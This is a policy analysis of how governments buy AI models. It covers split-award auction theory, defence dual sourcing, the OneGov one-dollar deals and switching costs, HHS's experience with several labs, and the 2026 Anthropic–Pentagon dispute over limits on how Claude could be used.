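American officials call one version of this "bidding to lose". A supplier bids high on the whole order to steer the buyer towards a split. *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) finds this behaviour among the higher-cost suppliers in its model, while low-cost suppliers bid aggressively for the whole order. Bids from one American defence purchase fit this pattern.

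Allowing splits can still save the buyer money. In that model, the work is split only when that is the cheapest way to do it. The buyer then pays less than it would in an all-or-nothing auction, but it pays more than it would in such an auction when one supplier wins everything. So allowing splits saves money overall if a split is likely to be the cheapest option.

That protection depends on the buyer being free to refuse a split. In the ministry example, the labs can't sustain a split if half the work costs each of them more than $50 million, because taking all of it is then more profitable. But if the ministry has announced that it will always use two labs and only two bid, each knows it will get half the work no matter what it charges. A government that promises four awards when only four or five labs could plausibly win them has a similar problem.

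*Auctions for Split-Award Contracts* finds that, with a fixed set of bidders, a buyer that divides its order into a large contract and a small one still expects to pay more than if it had bought everything from one of them. A company that loses the large contract can make money on the small one, so it won't bid for the large contract at a price that would earn it less. The result can change when bidding is expensive, because a second contract may attract companies that otherwise wouldn't bid.

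Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, are more pessimistic. They model defence procurement in several stages and find that a second source is often of limited value and in many cases lowers expected welfare compared with relying on the original producer. One reason is that a company puts effort into developing a design partly for the profit it will make on production. If the government may give that production to someone else, the company has less reason to make the design good or cheap.

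Anton and Yao find instead that splitting can encourage investment. The two results seem to conflict because the papers compare a second source with different alternatives. In Riordan and Sappington, the developer would otherwise keep all the production, while in Anton and Yao, either of two rivals might otherwise get nothing.

### Fighter engines

The best-known test involved Pratt & Whitney's F100, the engine that powered the F-15 and F-16 fighters. It sometimes stalled, and after some stalls the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. Gansler and colleagues report that by 1979 the Air Force believed Pratt & Whitney was not trying hard enough to fix the problem, partly because the company had no rival and expected to sell many spare parts. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative and asked both companies for bids in 1983. In February 1984 it gave General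 Electric three-quarters of the first year's order. The two companies then competed every year until 1994.

Pratt & Whitney had priced its offer so that costs rose sharply for anything less than the full order, which is close to the veto that Anton and Yao describe. The Air Force split the order anyway. GAO's *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that the Air Force had followed its own rules, but that the split cost more than giving the whole order to either company would have. The Air Force defended the extra cost by citing savings in later rounds, more responsive contractors and protection against a halt in production.

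Later rounds do seem to have saved money, though estimates differ. Sullivan estimates that savings over the first four years were nearly 30 per cent of the cost of buying engines and about 21 per cent of their whole-life cost, measured against the programme's baseline estimate. That baseline is a forecast, and if it was too high, the savings are overstated. Woolsey (2007), in *Institute for Defense Analyses Cost Estimate for the Joint Strike Fighter Engine*, examined the same contest together with a smaller one for Navy engines and estimated savings of 11 to 18 per cent of purchase costs. His figures don't subtract the cost of setting up the second supplier.

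The engines clearly got better. The original F100 cost $585 per flight hour to run, while General Electric's engine cost $215 to $315 and Pratt & Whitney's improved version cost $285 to $345. Competition was only part of the reason, as Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, also credit experienced managers, well-written contracts and the low technical risk of building on existing designs.

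When the Pentagon considered repeating the contest for the F-35, analysts disagreed about how much competition would have to save to repay the extra investment. Sullivan, of GAO, put the investment at $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion and thought savings of 10.3 to 12.3 per cent would repay it. Woolsey, testifying on the same day, put it at $8.8 billion, which would have required competition to cut purchase prices by 40 per cent, or the combined cost of purchase and support by 18 per cent. The Pentagon's own cost analysts put the required savings at 25.6 per cent, according to Gansler and colleagues, who say the three estimates differed mainly in their assumptions about who would pay for later improvements to the engines. GAO assumed that competition would make the companies pay.

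If the saving in the 1980s was 21 per cent, the same saving would have paid for the second engine on GAO's estimate but not on the Pentagon analysts'. The House of Representatives voted to end the engine's funding in February 2011. By then Pratt & Whitney's price had risen 24 per cent, from $6.7 million to $8.3 million per engine. The government had been paying for a rival engine throughout, but the two companies had not yet begun to bid against each other for orders.

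### Missiles

Missiles provide more cases than engines. Gansler and colleagues list 13 studies from 1964 to 1979 that found net savings of 12 to 52 per cent when the Pentagon brought in competition during production. But most of the programmes had started with a single supplier that had disappointed the Pentagon, and such a supplier may have been easy to beat. Woolsey tried to use studies of past competitions for the F-35 estimate but gave up because their methods differed and some did not explain what they had counted as savings.

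The Tomahawk cruise missile shows that a fall in price can overstate what a second supplier saves. From 1982 two companies each had a guaranteed 30 per cent of the yearly order and competed for the remaining 40 per cent. Reliability rose from 80 to 97 per cent, and the price per missile fell from about $2.75 million to $0.6 million. But a single company whose price fell by 20 per cent each time its cumulative output doubled would achieve the same fall after about seven doublings, for instance by going from 20 missiles to 2,300. To measure the second company's effect, one has to estimate what the first would have charged without it. The Navy's cost analysts expected savings of about $630 million from 1982 to 1994, which is substantial but much less than the fall in price suggests.

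*A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined four missile programmes and estimated that the government had lost money by dual sourcing each one. In their survey *Measuring the effectiveness of competition in defense procurement* (1990), Anton and Yao called for statistical models based on how companies could reasonably be expected to behave.

Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, addresses the selection problem using several years of data on tactical missiles. He finds that the Pentagon brought in second suppliers more often after quality problems and where companies would have found it hard to collude without an explicit agreement, but not because the first supplier had failed to cut costs. After correcting for this selection, he still finds that dual sourcing reduced costs significantly. This is the best evidence that a second supplier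 can save money, though it applies to programmes like those where officials chose to use one.

Lyon's earlier working paper, *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, covers 14 missile systems. It finds no savings for simple missiles, but lower unit costs for complex ones by the seventh year. That fits the theory, since rivals can guess each other's costs more easily when the product is simple. Lyon left open whether the savings outweighed the cost of transferring the technology and the loss of incentive to do research.

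### The Pentagon's cloud contracts

Cloud computing is a closer comparison for AI. In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded its JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, to Microsoft alone. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to the company had biased the decision. A judge halted the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021.

JEDI's replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. The four share a ceiling of $9 billion and compete for individual orders. The Pentagon committed no money at signing. Little is public about how it has divided the orders since, so outsiders can't tell whether the four are really competing or whether each mostly keeps the offices that already used its cloud. There is also no good way to compare JWCC's prices with what Microsoft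 would have charged under JEDI.

The clearest saving was time. More than three years passed between the two awards, and much of that delay arose because one company would win the whole contract, which gave the loser a strong reason to sue. Vendors have less reason to sue when an agency includes several of them.

### What changes when the product is a model

The experience curve matters much less for AI. Once a lab has trained a model, copying it costs almost nothing. Answering requests takes chips and electricity, but the lab's cost per answer depends on its business worldwide, and one government's orders are a small part of that. If the Pentagon moved half its work from Anthropic to OpenAI, neither lab's unit costs would rise by anything like 25 per cent.

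The loss of research incentive also matters less, because OpenAI and Google train their main models for private customers and would keep doing so if a ministry gave half its work to a rival. The incentive to develop special government versions, such as Claude Gov, could still weaken.

The state does pay twice for integration and security approval. If a second lab costs an agency $6 million to approve and connect in the first year and $2 million a year to maintain after that, the total over three years is $10 million. To break even, an agency that spends $20 million a year on models would need prices to fall by about 17 per cent, while one that spends $200 million a year would need a fall of less than 2 per cent. So the Pentagon could easily save money by adding a second lab, but a small health ministry would lose money unless it can use a shared platform such as USAi.

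Model fees may also be small compared with what integrators and service firms charge. If a lab's fees are a fifth of a system's cost, cutting them by 15 per cent lowers the total by 3 per cent. Competition between integrators could save more, but the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir would make that competition harder to arrange.

A government can get some of the benefit of rivalry without a second contract. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses describes how similar weapons compete through the budget. If one becomes too expensive, the armed forces buy more of the other, and the study notes that this is much more common than a formal contest. Fighter engines had no published price list, but AI labs publish their commercial prices, so an agency with a single vendor can cite rivals' prices in a negotiation. This gives the agency less leverage if the vendor knows that switching would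 take a year.

When a contract comes up again, the existing lab has much the same advantage as Anton and Yao's developer. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* finds that when suppliers learn by doing and entry is costly, splitting the first order sometimes lowers the expected cost of both rounds. For AI, that would mean giving a second lab enough work now to stay ready to bid next time.

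The engine contest worked because the companies kept competing. Sullivan contrasts it with programmes that allowed competition in only one phase, and with the Navy engine that Pratt & Whitney built to General Electric's drawings, an arrangement that gave the companies no reason to improve the design. AI labs already compete on design, and they release new models so often that an agency could divide the work again every year. The July 2025 awards do not appear to include such a mechanism. All four labs got the same sums, so none won a larger share by charging less. Labs will have a reason to cut prices only if the Pentagon makes later orders depend on price.

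Price is also hard to use as a test while some labs charge civilian agencies a dollar or less, because a second contract can't lower it much. For now, an agency that paid to integrate a second lab would be protecting itself against what the first may charge later. Letts, McGinn and Beutel argue in *Back to the Future* that weapons buyers should treat any savings as a bonus and keep second sources mainly so that someone can deliver in an emergency.

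## Do one-dollar deals leave agencies free to switch?

In August and September 2025, the four labs that had just won Pentagon agreements offered their models to every federal agency for a dollar or less. GSA negotiated the prices through its OneGov programme, and agencies could accept any or none of the offers. Officials presented the deals as a cheap way to adopt new tools. Critics expected agencies to become dependent on the tools and face higher prices at renewal. Two of the four offers ended in autumn 2026, so there is now some evidence about who was right.

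### The offers and what replaced them

The table sets the opening offers beside the terms that GSA listed in late November 2026.

| Lab | Opening price | Dates of the opening offer | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | August 2025 to September 2026 | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | August 2025 to October 2026 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
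| Google | $0.47 per agency | From August 2025, extended twice | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | From September 2025, for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

The four labs' offers differed. OpenAI offered a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for a dollar, but GSA promised unlimited use of the advanced models for only 60 days. Anthropic's offer covered Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies, and included technical help. xAI lent participating agencies engineers and gave them what GSA called an "upgrade path" to subscriptions with higher usage limits and versions that meet federal security standards. An agency with sensitive data could therefore soon need more than the 42-cent version.

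Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reports that Google added a 20 per cent discount on its own cloud services. This discount could matter more for switching than the price of Gemini. An agency that moves its files into Google's cloud because the model is nearly free will find the files harder to move out again.

GSA announced Anthropic's price as $1 per agency, but *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports it as $1 per user. Even at the per-user price, a department with 80,000 staff would have paid at most $80,000, which is very little for a year of a frontier model.

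*OneGov AI deals are ending* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, and that a GSA official said these had made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. In September, GSA put OneGov's total savings at nearly $1.7 billion and attributed $1.4 billion of that to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*).

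GSA gave these totals without explaining how it had calculated them. The AI figure works out at $400 per employee, or about $33 a month, which is roughly what a business might pay for a chatbot licence. The figure of 3.5 million is close to the whole federal civilian workforce plus the active-duty military. So GSA may have multiplied a commercial price by the number of people who could log in. If it did, the total is too high, because agencies would never have bought that many licences. For example, an agency with 10,000 staff that would otherwise have paid for 1,000 licences at $400 each has saved $400,000, but counting every employee would put the saving at $4 million. OpenAI counts a little over a million users across federal, state and local government, which also suggests that many people with access to these tools don't use them.

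### Why a vendor might start by charging almost nothing

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) surveys the economics of markets where changing suppliers is expensive. Vendors in such markets tend to invest in new customers by offering them bargains at a loss, then earn a return by charging more once those customers depend on them.

Suppose an agency has used one lab's model for a year at a nominal price. A rival offers an equally good model for $2 million a year, but switching would cost $1.5 million in new software connections, testing and retraining. Over a two-year renewal, the rival would therefore cost $5.5 million in all. The current lab can charge up to $2.75 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving.

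The agency may still have saved money. It paid almost nothing in the first year and $5.5 million over the next two, while three years with the rival would have cost $6 million. The free year was worth $2 million to the agency, and the lab could recover only $1.5 million of that.

But the lab can charge the premium again at the next renewal if leaving is still as expensive. After two renewals at $2.75 million a year, the agency will have spent $11 million over five years, compared with $10 million for a rival that held its price at $2 million a year. Short renewals make this worse because they give the lab more chances to raise the price.

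By the same arithmetic, if an agency halves its switching cost to $750,000, the most the lab can charge falls to about $2.4 million a year, and the agency saves up to $750,000 over the renewal without switching. This gives even an agency that is happy with its vendor a practical reason to seek the data portability that M-25-22 recommends.

Farrell and Klemperer note that vendors competing hard for new customers may give away in opening bargains most of what they expect to earn later, so customers don't always lose. The pattern can still do harm, because buyers choose a vendor for its opening price rather than its quality over several years. In government, the bargain and the later bill can also fall to different people. GSA announces the saving in the first year, while an agency's budget office has to find the money in the second or third.

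The simple version of the theory also assumes that each buyer starts with one vendor, but under OneGov four labs made nearly the same offer within two months. An agency that accepted several offers would have staff who knew several models, and moving work between those models would be cheaper than moving it to an unfamiliar one. Nominal prices could therefore leave an agency freer to switch than if it had bought one lab's product at full price.

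### Buying-in, habit and bargaining power

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's main purchasing rulebook, uses the term "buying-in" for bidding below cost in the hope of making up the loss later. The practice isn't banned, but according to section 3.501 it may reduce competition or lead to poor performance. Under the rules, officials should seek a price commitment covering as much of the whole programme as is practical, and stop the vendor from recovering its losses through contract changes or later contracts.

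The OneGov deals of 2025 fitted these rules badly. Most ran for about a year and had no public price for later years. Officials would also struggle to stop a lab from recovering its losses on a commercial product such as ChatGPT, because they don't normally see what the product costs its maker.

In a March 2026 paper, the procurement law scholar Tillipman made the buying-in argument about OneGov. She argues that a nominal price makes the purchase look exciting and low-risk, but the real costs come later, as the agency runs the system, depends on it and bargains from a weaker position. She says the promotional price can be well below the normal one, and agencies usually can't find out the renewal terms in advance.

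It is less clear that the labs meant to buy in as the rulebook defines it, because they had other reasons to give their models away. They wanted publicity and the goodwill of an administration that was promoting AI, and none could comfortably stay out once OpenAI had signed. An agency that has come to depend on a model will find it just as hard to switch, whatever the lab intended.

Tillipman's best point is that habit can make agencies reluctant to switch. She accepts that the deals may not create traditional, technical lock-in to a single product. But staff build up projects, saved prompts and routines, and most people then stay with what they have because moving is a nuisance. She told a webinar that if she had to destroy her own Claude account, with the projects in it, "I would weep". If an agency takes away a favourite tool, staff may also keep using it privately. FedScoop cites a Thomson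 Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

She concludes that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal", and that they should secure good terms while the price is still low. Her remedies include binding prices for after the promotion ends, limits on pilots, a running record of how much each agency depends on a tool, and public disclosure of renewal terms.

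GSA responds that buying together gives the government more bargaining power. Laura Stanton, then acting head of the GSA branch that runs OneGov, said that when agencies buy separately they pay for the same things twice, accept differing terms and "ultimately end up losing leverage". Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected the trial year to help with setting renewal prices. He told FedScoop in December 2025 that those prices would probably not be $1, but that labs could base them on measured usage and the cost of serving it, and show the government the figures.

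Both arguments can be right. Pooling orders strengthens the government against a lab because the lab could lose every agency's orders at once. But GSA can credibly threaten to drop a lab only if the agencies can do without it, and Tillipman argues that they increasingly can't. Labs also see the usage figures that Barbaccia wanted, so they can tell which agencies use their models most heavily. Those agencies would probably find it hardest to leave.

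### The Ask Sage protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia business that sells AI software to the government, tried to stop the OpenAI and Anthropic deals in August 2025. It filed protests with GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, told Washington Technology that these were one-year deals "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five" (*Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2025).

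Ask Sage argued that the prices broke the rules for commercial products, that the deals bypassed competition requirements and would lock agencies in, and that the products didn't meet federal security standards. It filed a third protest on much the same grounds when GSA added Google's 47-cent deal later that month, as Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports.

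GAO dismissed the OpenAI and Anthropic protests in December without considering whether any of this was true. It explained in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) that GSA had changed the price list in an existing contract with Carahsoft, a reseller that offers the products of more than 300 companies, rather than awarding OpenAI a new contract. GAO generally reviews contract awards and leaves later changes to the agency.

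An exception applies when a change is so large that it goes beyond the original contract, because the agency should then have held a competition. But only an actual or potential bidder for the contract can invoke it. Ask Sage also sells through Carahsoft, the contract holder, so GAO treated it as a supplier rather than a potential bidder. GAO accepted that the deal might hurt Ask Sage's sales but held that this did not give the company a direct enough interest. GAO's parallel ruling on Anthropic uses the same reasoning.

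Chaillan then said the deals guaranteed the "squandering of billions in taxpayer dollars", according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025). He offered no evidence for that figure, and his company had an obvious interest, since few agencies will pay for an AI product if they can get ChatGPT for a dollar. His question about the second year was still fair, and GAO's ruling meant that nobody had to answer it before the deals ran out.

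The ruling also shows how a government can avoid a contest over a very large purchase. GSA made ChatGPT available to the whole federal workforce by editing a price list, and the company that objected had no right to have its objection heard on the merits. A multi-vendor strategy is supposed to keep suppliers competing, but a lab or software company that can't match a one-dollar price can hardly compete. The labs that could afford to give their models away were all large and well funded.

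### The health department's year with three labs

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is a good test of whether several cheap deals leave an agency free to switch. It made ChatGPT available to all its staff in autumn 2025 and added Claude in December. Alder reports in *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* that the deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, encouraged staff to use either model or to "ask both and compare the responses". Google's Gemini was also available by the following March. HHS then had several vendors, as supporters of that approach recommend, and had paid very little for them.

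In early March 2026, after President Trump's order against Anthropic, HHS disabled Claude for its staff in a single day. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes the email, which told staff to move their work to another approved tool. A spokesperson confirmed to Fierce Biotech, in *HHS bans Claude AI tool*, that ChatGPT and Gemini remained available. HHS was free to switch in the narrow sense that nobody had to negotiate a contract or wait for security approval.

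Moving the work was harder. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, had a chatbot called Elsa, originally built on Claude. An FDA employee told NOTUS that reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts for it, and that the ban would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The employee said there was no substitute for Claude in serious scientific work. Elsa already offered Gemini, which the FDA told staff would become the main model.

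This account comes from one anonymous person, who was predicting the damage more than measuring it. The dates also weaken the case against the dollar deals. Eighteen months before March 2026 was September 2024, almost a year before OneGov offered Claude to anyone. The FDA came to depend on Claude through a project that officials had begun separately, and it would probably have done so even if Anthropic had charged full price.

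The ban was short-lived at GSA. The law firm Goodwin (2026) records that GSA had removed Anthropic from its main price list and from USAi. After a court blocked the order, GSA restored the company's products on 3 April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. HHS could then return to Claude.

In June HHS began to prepare for a proper purchase. It asked for fixed-price pilots with several AI vendors at once, each giving up to 1,000 "power users" unlimited access to advanced models (Washington Technology, *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots*, 2026). The department wanted to see which tasks these users gave the models, how much they used them, and which features would need more security work (Government Executive, 2026). The design was sensible because officials could compare several vendors on the department's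 own work and learn what heavy use looked like before they had to pay for it by the token.

On 19 October, twelve days before the $1 offer was due to end, HHS announced that it intended to give Anthropic a contract without competition. Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, reports that HHS called the contract a "limited continuity of services award", meant to last until the department could hold a competition. HHS plans to choose several vendors under a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement that lets an agency place orders as needed.

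HHS justified the award by arguing that only Claude could meet its needs, which it listed as chat, drafting, summarising, data analysis, access through applications, and administrative controls. It reasoned that Claude is Anthropic's own model family and that the requirement was to continue the existing Claude deployment. The same reasoning would make any product irreplaceable, since only Microsoft, for example, can continue to supply Microsoft Word.

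Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She said it described fairly general chatbot services, and that if switching had become too troublesome or expensive, HHS had negotiated badly despite many warnings. In March, HHS had told its own staff that two other tools were approved replacements, so it is hard to see how Claude had become the only suitable tool by October.

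HHS could offer a better defence than the one in its notice by arguing that a short bridge can cost less than switching, even for an agency willing to leave. It expects to hold a competition soon, and Claude might win a place in it. Moving everyone off Claude for a few months and then back would mean paying to switch twice. In the earlier example, six extra months at the highest price the lab could charge would cost the agency $375,000 more than using the rival, while a single move would cost $1.5 million.

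Whether this bridge is cheap depends on its price and length, but Alder reported no value for the award, and neither HHS nor Anthropic answered FedScoop's questions. The bridge could also become permanent. Each month that staff keep working in Claude adds to the projects and habits that Tillipman describes, and the planned competition may be delayed.

HHS may have preferred the better model. An agency that stays with Claude because it analyses drug studies more accurately is not locked in, and the FDA employee's complaint was mostly about quality. To distinguish preference from lock-in, officials would need to run the same tasks through Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and see whether Claude's lead was worth the price. The June pilots could supply such results. In the October notice, HHS relied on continuity instead, which suggests that it either did not have the results yet or did not find them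 decisive.

### What the first renewals show

The renewal terms have so far been milder than Tillipman feared. OpenAI sells agencies tokens at half price, charges no access fee and waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new deal has no minimum purchase. Google and xAI still charge cents. None of the four companies has used the end of a promotion to charge agencies more than its commercial customers pay.

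One reason may be how OneGov sets prices. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a vendor that has to charge old and new customers the same price must choose between profiting from the old ones and attracting new ones. OpenAI's offer is open to state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies, and the company says it extends access to about 23 million people. OpenAI has only about a million government users so far, far fewer than it could still attract. Its incentive to keep prices low could weaken once most governments have chosen their tools.

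The new terms also make it easier to use several labs. An agency that pays for licences must buy a second set to add a second lab. If it pays only for use, it can split its requests between two labs and pay about the same in fees as it would with one, provided their prices are similar. It can also move a single task, such as summarising public comments, without moving the rest. It still has to cover the costs of connecting and approving the second lab.

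A percentage discount gives limited protection, though. It applies to the lab's list price, so the bill rises if the lab raises that price. The bill can also rise when the price stays the same, because newer models often reason at length before answering and the agency pays for those tokens too. To find out which lab is cheaper, an agency has to compare the cost of a finished task, not just the discounts. If two labs have the same list price but the first lab's model needs twice as many tokens for the same job, a 50 per cent discount from the first lab is a worse deal than 40 per cent off from the second.

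Usage bills are also hard to predict. Wilkinson cites the analyst firm Gartner, which finds that vendors are not open enough about how they count and charge for tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, warns that "a small group of power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. With Anthropic's 40 per cent discount, Claude Opus 5.5 costs an agency $2.40 per million tokens sent and $12 per million received. In an agency with 10,000 users, 9,500 might ask occasional questions, with each user sending 200,000 tokens and receiving 50,000 a month. The other 500 might run agents that read large numbers of files, with each user sending 100 million tokens and receiving 5 million a month. An occasional user would then cost about $1 a month, and a heavy user $300.

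The whole agency would pay about $160,000 a month, or $1.9 million a year, and the heavy users would account for 94 per cent of it. If another 500 people learned to use agents, the bill would almost double. These usage figures are invented, but usage could easily grow that much within one budget year as staff found the tool useful. An agency that had paid $1 the year before would have had little reason to set aside the money.

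GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. Limits control spending but also lose some of the benefit, because the people who reach them will often be those who have found the best uses for the tool. An agency could instead send routine requests to a cheaper model and keep the expensive one for work that needs it. To do that, it would have to know which requests are routine, and most agencies have gone a year without a financial reason to find out.

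Usage pricing could increase switching, because a large bill may push an agency towards a rival. It could also favour whichever lab is still nearly free. An agency that faces a sudden charge for ChatGPT or Claude in the middle of a budget year can move some of its staff to Gemini for 47 cents, and Google may be extending its offer for that reason. Those staff would then get used to a product whose own price is due to change in February 2027. On its page for the original offer, Carahsoft warned customers that they must renew at a price per user, but it did not name the price.

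OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers will face a harder test when their discounts end, within about a month of each other, around the start of 2029. By then some agencies will have relied on the same models for more than three years, and many more processes will run on them than in 2026. The purchasing rules already suggest agreeing prices for later years before agencies become dependent. Agencies are in a better position to ask for that now, while two of the four labs are still charging cents, than they will be in late 2028.

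## Does competition among labs give the state its way on terms of use?

Governments bargain with labs over permitted uses as well as prices. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon barred Claude from military work and got other labs' models on its own terms. The case is weaker evidence than it looks that competition lets the state set the terms, because officials also made legal threats unrelated to competition, and Anthropic never gave in.

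### How much a lab can hold out for

A lab can insist on limits on use that cost the state at most the difference in value between its model and the next-best lab's. Suppose a ministry values lab A's model at $100 million a year and lab B's at $85 million, when both charge the same price and set no limits on use. Lab A then wants to forbid certain uses. If those uses are worth $10 million a year to the ministry, lab A's model is still worth $90 million, and the ministry accepts the limits. If they are worth $20 million, the model's value drops to $80 million, and the ministry does better with lab B. Lab A's limits can therefore cost the ministry up to $15 million a year before it switches. If lab A had no rival, they could cost almost $100 million before the ministry preferred to do without AI.

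Lab A can ask for more if it is hard to leave. If moving to lab B costs $12 million, the ministry will accept limits from lab A that cost it up to $27 million in the first year. Lab A can also keep its limits more easily if lab B insists on the same ones. A ban on uses worth $20 million then lowers the value of both models, to $80 million and $65 million, so the ministry stays with lab A and accepts the ban. Competition therefore threatens a safeguard only when at least one capable lab is willing to drop it.

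This calculation shows when the ministry will leave, but not whether the lab will give in. A lab that cares more about its limits than about the contract will let the ministry leave. The ministry then gets its terms from another lab, but with a model it values at $15 million a year less.

### The dispute over Claude

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling on Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits or see what officials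 asked Claude to do. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the award of July 2025.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael argued about the terms by email for three months and exchanged draft wording.

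Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

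The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Michael also feared that Anthropic wanted a say in live operations. He told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, the company's leaders had said officials would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander could reasonably object to needing a company's permission during an operation.

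Politics made the argument worse. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) describes defence officials as irate that a company they saw as leftist could have any say over military operations. One senior official told Axios that Amodei's objections were "ideological".

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply chain risk designation is a legal finding that a vendor's product endangers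 national security, and it lets agencies exclude the product.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

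The formal designation is dated 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### What the other labs accepted

For unclassified work, OpenAI had already accepted the Pentagon's main demand. On 9 February it announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had asked for "all lawful uses" and that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment.

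OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI says that the models run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field, that its own safety systems stay in place, and that its cleared staff remain involved. It argues that these conditions make its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract. The Intercept concludes that the agreement's wording lets the government do anything it considers legal. Both accounts could be accurate, because the contract may permit a use that OpenAI's safety systems would still block. However, those systems offer little protection if the Pentagon can have them loosened.

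Contract records obtained by The Intercept show what the Pentagon wanted. The disputed version of OpenAI's contract uses the phrase "minimal refusal rates" to describe "OpenAI Mission Models", which the company was to test and refine for national security work. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government agreed on an expanded contract on 6 February. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. The Pentagon now backs OpenAI's denial that the phrase is in the signed contract, and its lawyer promised to supply the correct version but gave no date.

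If the disputed version was the signed one, OpenAI gave up a great deal three weeks before Anthropic's deadline. If OpenAI's account is right, it struck out something the Pentagon wanted and still won the larger agreement later that month. That would mean labs can bargain over how their models behave even when rivals are available. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the passage with any sensitive details removed.

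Less is public about the other agreements. Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a Google agreement for classified work that allows "any lawful government purpose" and says xAI also has a deal to supply models for classified use. The German broadcaster DW quotes the department describing the permitted purpose of the May 2026 classified-network agreements as "lawful operational use". A July letter from Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. So the Pentagon clearly got its preferred wording from Google, and broadly from the rest, but outsiders can't tell which companies kept technical controls like those OpenAI describes.

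### GSA's draft clause

The General Services Administration tried to settle the same question for civilian agencies with a standard contract clause. On 6 March, a week after the break with Anthropic, it published a draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which contracting officers would have to include in AI contracts.

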